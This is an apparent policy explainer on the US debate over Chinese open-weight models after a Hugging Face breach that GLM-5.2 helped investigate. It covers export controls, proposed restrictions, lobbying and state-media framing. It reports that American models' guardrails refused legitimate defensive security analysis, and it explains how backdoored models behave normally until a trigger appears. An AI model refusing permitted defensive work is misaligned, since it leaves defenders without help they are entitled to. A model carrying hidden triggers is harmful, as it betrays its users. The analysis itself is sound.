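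If attackers mostly stayed with older, cheaper models or stolen hosted accounts, holding back the newest open-weight model would protect fewer people than the model's critics expect. It would also help to know what attackers do when a provider bans them. Monitoring achieves little if most are working again within a day. If many give up or make mistakes, Saxe was right that being watched held them back.

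For defenders, the important number is how many flaws organisations fix before anyone exploits them. Z.ai's count of more than 2,400 flaws would be much stronger evidence for its "open shield" if the company also showed how many of them software makers had fixed, and how many users had installed the fixes, before GLM-5.3 became public. Advocates of open-weight models would also need more investigations like Hugging Face's, preferably at companies whose main business isn't hosting AI models.

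## How did the episode affect the American debate over Chinese open-weight models?

The episode gave opponents of a ban on Chinese AI models a good example, but there is little sign that it changed American policy. The push for restrictions was mainly a response to a different model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July, the same day Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Trump administration officials discussed several limits on Chinese models that month and then backed off. In November they were considering a milder measure that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

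### The export rules already in force

Z.ai had been on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, for 17 months when it released GLM-5.2. The list names organisations that the US government thinks are acting against its national security or foreign policy interests. On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department added ten Chinese organisations for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025). The rule in the Federal Register (2025) lists Z.ai under its older name, Zhipu AI. The company objected that the decision had no factual basis and said it already had the core technology it needed, according to Zhang (2025) in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*.

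The listing requires a licence to export goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to Z.ai, and officials refuse these licences by default. It does not cover downloading a model that Z.ai has published, so it did not hinder Hugging Face's investigation.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that putting more Chinese AI companies on the list would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". Z.ai's case suggests a weaker effect, since American companies were using its models freely a year and a half after it was listed. A listing might still deter cautious companies or make it harder to do business with the developer directly.

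In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American company, that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody.

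The Associated Press confirmed the order the same day in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), published by ABC News. Anthropic complained that the government had not specified its national security concerns. The controls ended two and a half weeks later, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X, according to Fortune (2026).

According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day and promised access without borders, although the files weren't available until 16 June. Foreign customers who had lost Fable 5 overnight had an obvious reason to want a model that nobody could switch off. The argument for open-weight models as a safeguard against American restrictions therefore predated the breach by a month, and Hugging Face's experience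 extended it to an American company.

### What Washington considered

Axios reported that administration officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation had blocked four attempts to limit Chinese models in 2025. Some of those officials had since left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and the release of Kimi K3 gave supporters of limits a new opportunity. Earlier in July, before Kimi K3 came out, Semafor had reported that a senior White House official had not ruled out action on China-related concerns about open models.

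The most detailed account of the July talks comes from the New York Times, which The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick spent weeks debating whether to intervene. Together, the two accounts give the following proposals:

| Proposal | Who discussed it | What it would limit | Outcome |
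|---|---|---|---|
| Put more Chinese AI companies on the Entity List | Commerce Department in 2025; Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick in July 2026 | Exports to those companies | Dropped in 2025, shelved in 2026 |
| Publish an official warning about Chinese AI companies | National Security Agency and the White House cyber office, 2025 | Private use, by discouraging it | Dropped |
| Let US companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | White House, 2025 | Hosting | Dropped |
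| Use supply-chain powers against Chinese open-weight models | Commerce Department, 2025 | Unclear, since the drafts are not public | Dropped |
| Impose sanctions, or ban US cloud companies from doing business with the developers | Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick, July 2026 | Business with the developers | Shelved |
| Set rules on which models federal agencies may use | Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick, July 2026 | Government use | Unresolved in August |

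All of these were aimed at Chinese companies or their models. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, was too broad in its headline, which described the US as considering a ban on "open-weight AI" in general. The closest thing to a general ban in the reporting comes from one of Axios's anonymous sources, who claimed that leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for one every three to five months. That describes lobbying, and the government did not adopt the idea.

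None of the proposals would have stopped Chinese companies from releasing models, which is hard for the US government to do because the companies can publish them from China. Most would not have affected Hugging Face's forensic work, since Hugging Face ran its own copy of GLM-5.2. The hosting proposal would have hurt Hugging Face much more, because its main business is distributing other people's models.

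The investigation itself would have been illegal only if the government had banned private use of the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* pointed out that an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce on files people can download. A well-known company like Hugging Face would probably obey a ban, but a criminal with a copy would not. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Big cloud companies are one possible chokepoint, because a few of them supply much of the computing power large models need.

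### Who wanted restrictions, and who opposed them

The administration's most prominent complaint was about copying. In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign companies of exploiting American AI models and singled out China (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In July he said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Fable 5, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that legal experts consider this practice, called distillation, a grey area rather than a clear case of theft. It is also more a grievance of American AI companies than a danger to people who use the models.

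In Congress, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. They wrote to Airbnb, to the food delivery company DoorDash and to Anysphere, which had built a programming model on a version of Kimi. The story also reports that China hawks fear Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent.

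OpenAI's position is less clear. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made clear on 23 July that he did not support a ban, Fortune (2026) reported, and the company told the Times that both open and closed models have a role. These accounts could both be true if OpenAI wanted restrictions short of a ban. Anthropic declined to comment to the Times. Both companies were planning to go public and stood to gain if cheaper competitors disappeared.

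Their opponents also had money at stake. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two companies would lock in their lead, and lobbied the White House, arguing that open models speed up innovation and cyber defence. Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who runs a model, so it benefits when more companies run their own. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

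Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led a public letter on 24 July, which Palantir and Meta also signed. In the text, published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories argue that the United States needs a strong open ecosystem so that start-ups and universities can build on advanced models without training their own. Someone could accept this argument for American open-weight models and still want to ban Chinese ones. But in July there were few good American alternatives, and Axios called them "limited at best" next to the cheaper Chinese models. By November Reuters could list Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam.

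Smaller companies directly defended access to the Chinese models. Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios on 22 July asking for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, according to The Next Web. Signatories included the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed testing every model for dangers such as hacking ability and allowing only those that pass into the American market. This has the advantage of treating dangerous American and Chinese models the same way. But a failed test would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

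### How the two sides used the Hugging Face case

The best-known political reaction came from David Sacks, whom Axios describes as an outside White House adviser and Fortune as the administration's former AI and crypto czar. Forlini reported on 20 July that Sacks had posted about the case on X, writing that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". He saw "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models handle. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also cited Kimi K3, which he said had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on.

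Sacks has a point about lost business, but he left out that the government's own June order had led Anthropic to tighten Fable 5's guardrails. His argument also applies only to some tasks. GLM-5.2 helped because Z.ai could not refuse a request made on Hugging Face's own machines, and it could not have refused an attacker either.

Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, focused on the practical problem. He told CNBC that the company had first tried several leading models, including Fable 5, and that "the guardrails couldn't determine that we were trying to defend versus attacking". His remarks were published on 24 July, three days before Hugging Face's technical timeline named the Claude models. ChinaTechNews.com's *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026), which repeats them, presents the case as evidence that limiting Chinese models would be hard. But Jernite's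 complaint is about American guardrails, and an American open-weight model of similar quality would have solved the problem.

The case also fed a fear that American AI companies would lose customers to China, which was how a July Reuters story carried by AsiaOne opened. Refusals are probably a small part of the competition, since few customers ever need to analyse attack code, while all of them pay for what they use. Bresnick, an analyst interviewed by Fortune (2026), said that cost and the ability to adapt a model drove companies to Chinese AI, and that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" to regulation made matters worse.

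### Which risks does running the model locally remove?

Worries about Chinese models can concern at least four things: data sent to China, hidden behaviour in the parameters, biased answers and commercial dependence. Running GLM-5.2 on one's own machines completely removes only the first.

People who use Z.ai's hosted service send their prompts to the company in China. They can avoid this by using an American host, which then receives the prompts instead, or by running a downloaded copy on a closed server, which sends no data out. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them all through approved US-based providers.

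A developer can train a model to have a backdoor, which means it behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger and then does something harmful. For example, a model might write safe code for everyone except users whose prompts mention a certain company. The backdoor is part of the model's parameters, so anyone who downloads the model downloads the backdoor too.

Ordinary testing will probably miss a backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger. If the trigger were one exact sequence of four tokens, GLM-5.2's vocabulary of 154,880 tokens would allow about 5.8 × 10²⁰ possible triggers. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 18 million years. Researchers have better methods than guessing, but none can guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

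Running a model locally limits the damage it can do. A model without internet access cannot send stolen passwords out, and its maker cannot change it after the download. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* lists among the advantages of open models that users can keep a fixed version, inspect its behaviour and run it offline. A backdoored model could still label evidence of a real theft as harmless.

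How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. Z.ai had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI's agents, although Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were when it chose the model. A power company investigating a suspected intrusion by the Chinese state would have much more reason to worry, and should check important findings with a model from another country. One of Axios's sources described a push within the government to highlight "potential backdoors" in Chinese models, but did not describe any found in GLM-5.2.

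A model may avoid or slant answers on subjects such as Taiwan because of how its developer trained it, and it will do so wherever it runs. Further training can reduce this. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen that it says it "substantially retrained" to meet its own standards of accuracy and neutrality. Political bias makes little difference to decoding a payload, but it could matter if a team asked the model who was behind an attack.

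*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese AI companies' strategy with how Huawei built its telecoms business: "Give the weights away, sell the stack around it, own the dependency." A company with a local copy can keep the version it has, because Z.ai cannot take back files it released under the MIT licence. But the next version may come under a different licence, as GLM-5.3 did.

The Chinese government could also cut off the supply of open-weight models. In July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported that Beijing was weighing controls on model parameters, training data and chip designs. Relying on American hosted models carries a similar risk, as Anthropic's foreign customers found out in June, and they had no copy to fall back on.

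Moolenaar told Reuters that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. Hidden behaviour, bias and dependence do remain risks, but for Hugging Face's purposes they were probably smaller than the risk it avoided by not sending live passwords to another company during a breach.

### How Chinese state media used the case

On 23 July the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, presented the case as proof that China's approach to AI was better. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quoted Chen Jing, vice president of a Chinese research institute, as saying the incident had exposed "structural flaws" in America's closed approach to AI. He argued that strict filters shut out defenders and that openness gives security teams more flexibility. Liu Dian of Fudan University called on China and the United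 States to cooperate on monitoring risks and responding to security problems.

The newspaper took most of its facts from Reuters and described the refusals accurately. It then used the episode to argue against American restrictions in general, citing the start-ups' letter and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's view that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models. It also quoted the Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian, but he was responding to Kratsios's accusation about Moonshot, not to the breach.

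The article reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year and six of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter. The download figure comes from a report from the spring, so the breach could not have affected it. The Global Times praised China's commitment to openness but did not mention that Beijing was considering its own export controls, which Li had reported the day before.

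A milder version appeared on 28 July in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. Wei (2026) argued in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that closed models are not inherently safer and that governments must cooperate on the risks. The headline again credited GLM-5.2 with stopping the attack. Discussing such coverage, Reuters noted that Chinese state media increasingly describe open models as an answer to an American "AI Iron Curtain".

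### What the US government did by December 2026

The administration's main decision of the summer did not restrict open-weight models. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing the most capable models before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies submit closed models voluntarily, and the framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that some open-weight models could still face review later if their capabilities increased sharply.

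The framework did not settle what to do about Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios it was "never going to be the right tool" for them. An anonymous source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want Washington's goodwill, which Chinese companies do not need. Separate negotiations covered access and government purchasing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

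On the same day, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators criticised the process on different grounds, demanding answers about the administration's unpredictable treatment of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

In late July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List to protect American investment in AI. By mid-October it had not listed any over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). The Chinese president's visit to Washington in September may have contributed to the delay, since people in the industry had told the New York Times they expected no hard measures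 before it.

The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that the administration was also working on a rule to curb China's remote access to advanced chips. The rule could slow the development of future Chinese models but would not restrict Americans' use of existing ones.

CTB with Zhou Zhou lists purchasing bans among the ways Washington was restricting Chinese models. Whatever bans existed did not stop all government use. In September, Reuters found that a US government website was using Alibaba's model to help people search proposed federal regulations, even though the FBI had accused the company of copying Anthropic's technology. Private use also continued, and in October the three most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese.

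Reuters reported that by 20 November officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. The Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use of the models through bad publicity without angering industry or Beijing. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support. Moolenaar welcomed the proposal, and the Chinese embassy said it opposed politicising technology.

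It is unclear whether any official US document on Chinese models cites the Hugging Face breach. The White House does not plan to publish the August framework, and the disclosure plan is known only from people who described it to Reuters. In their reported statements, Kratsios and Bessent discussed copying, while Moolenaar discussed the risks of Chinese models spreading. Sacks was the prominent Washington figure who cited the breach, and he used it to argue for looser limits on American models.

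The disclosure rule would have put very little burden on Hugging Face, which had already announced on its website in July that it was using GLM-5.2.
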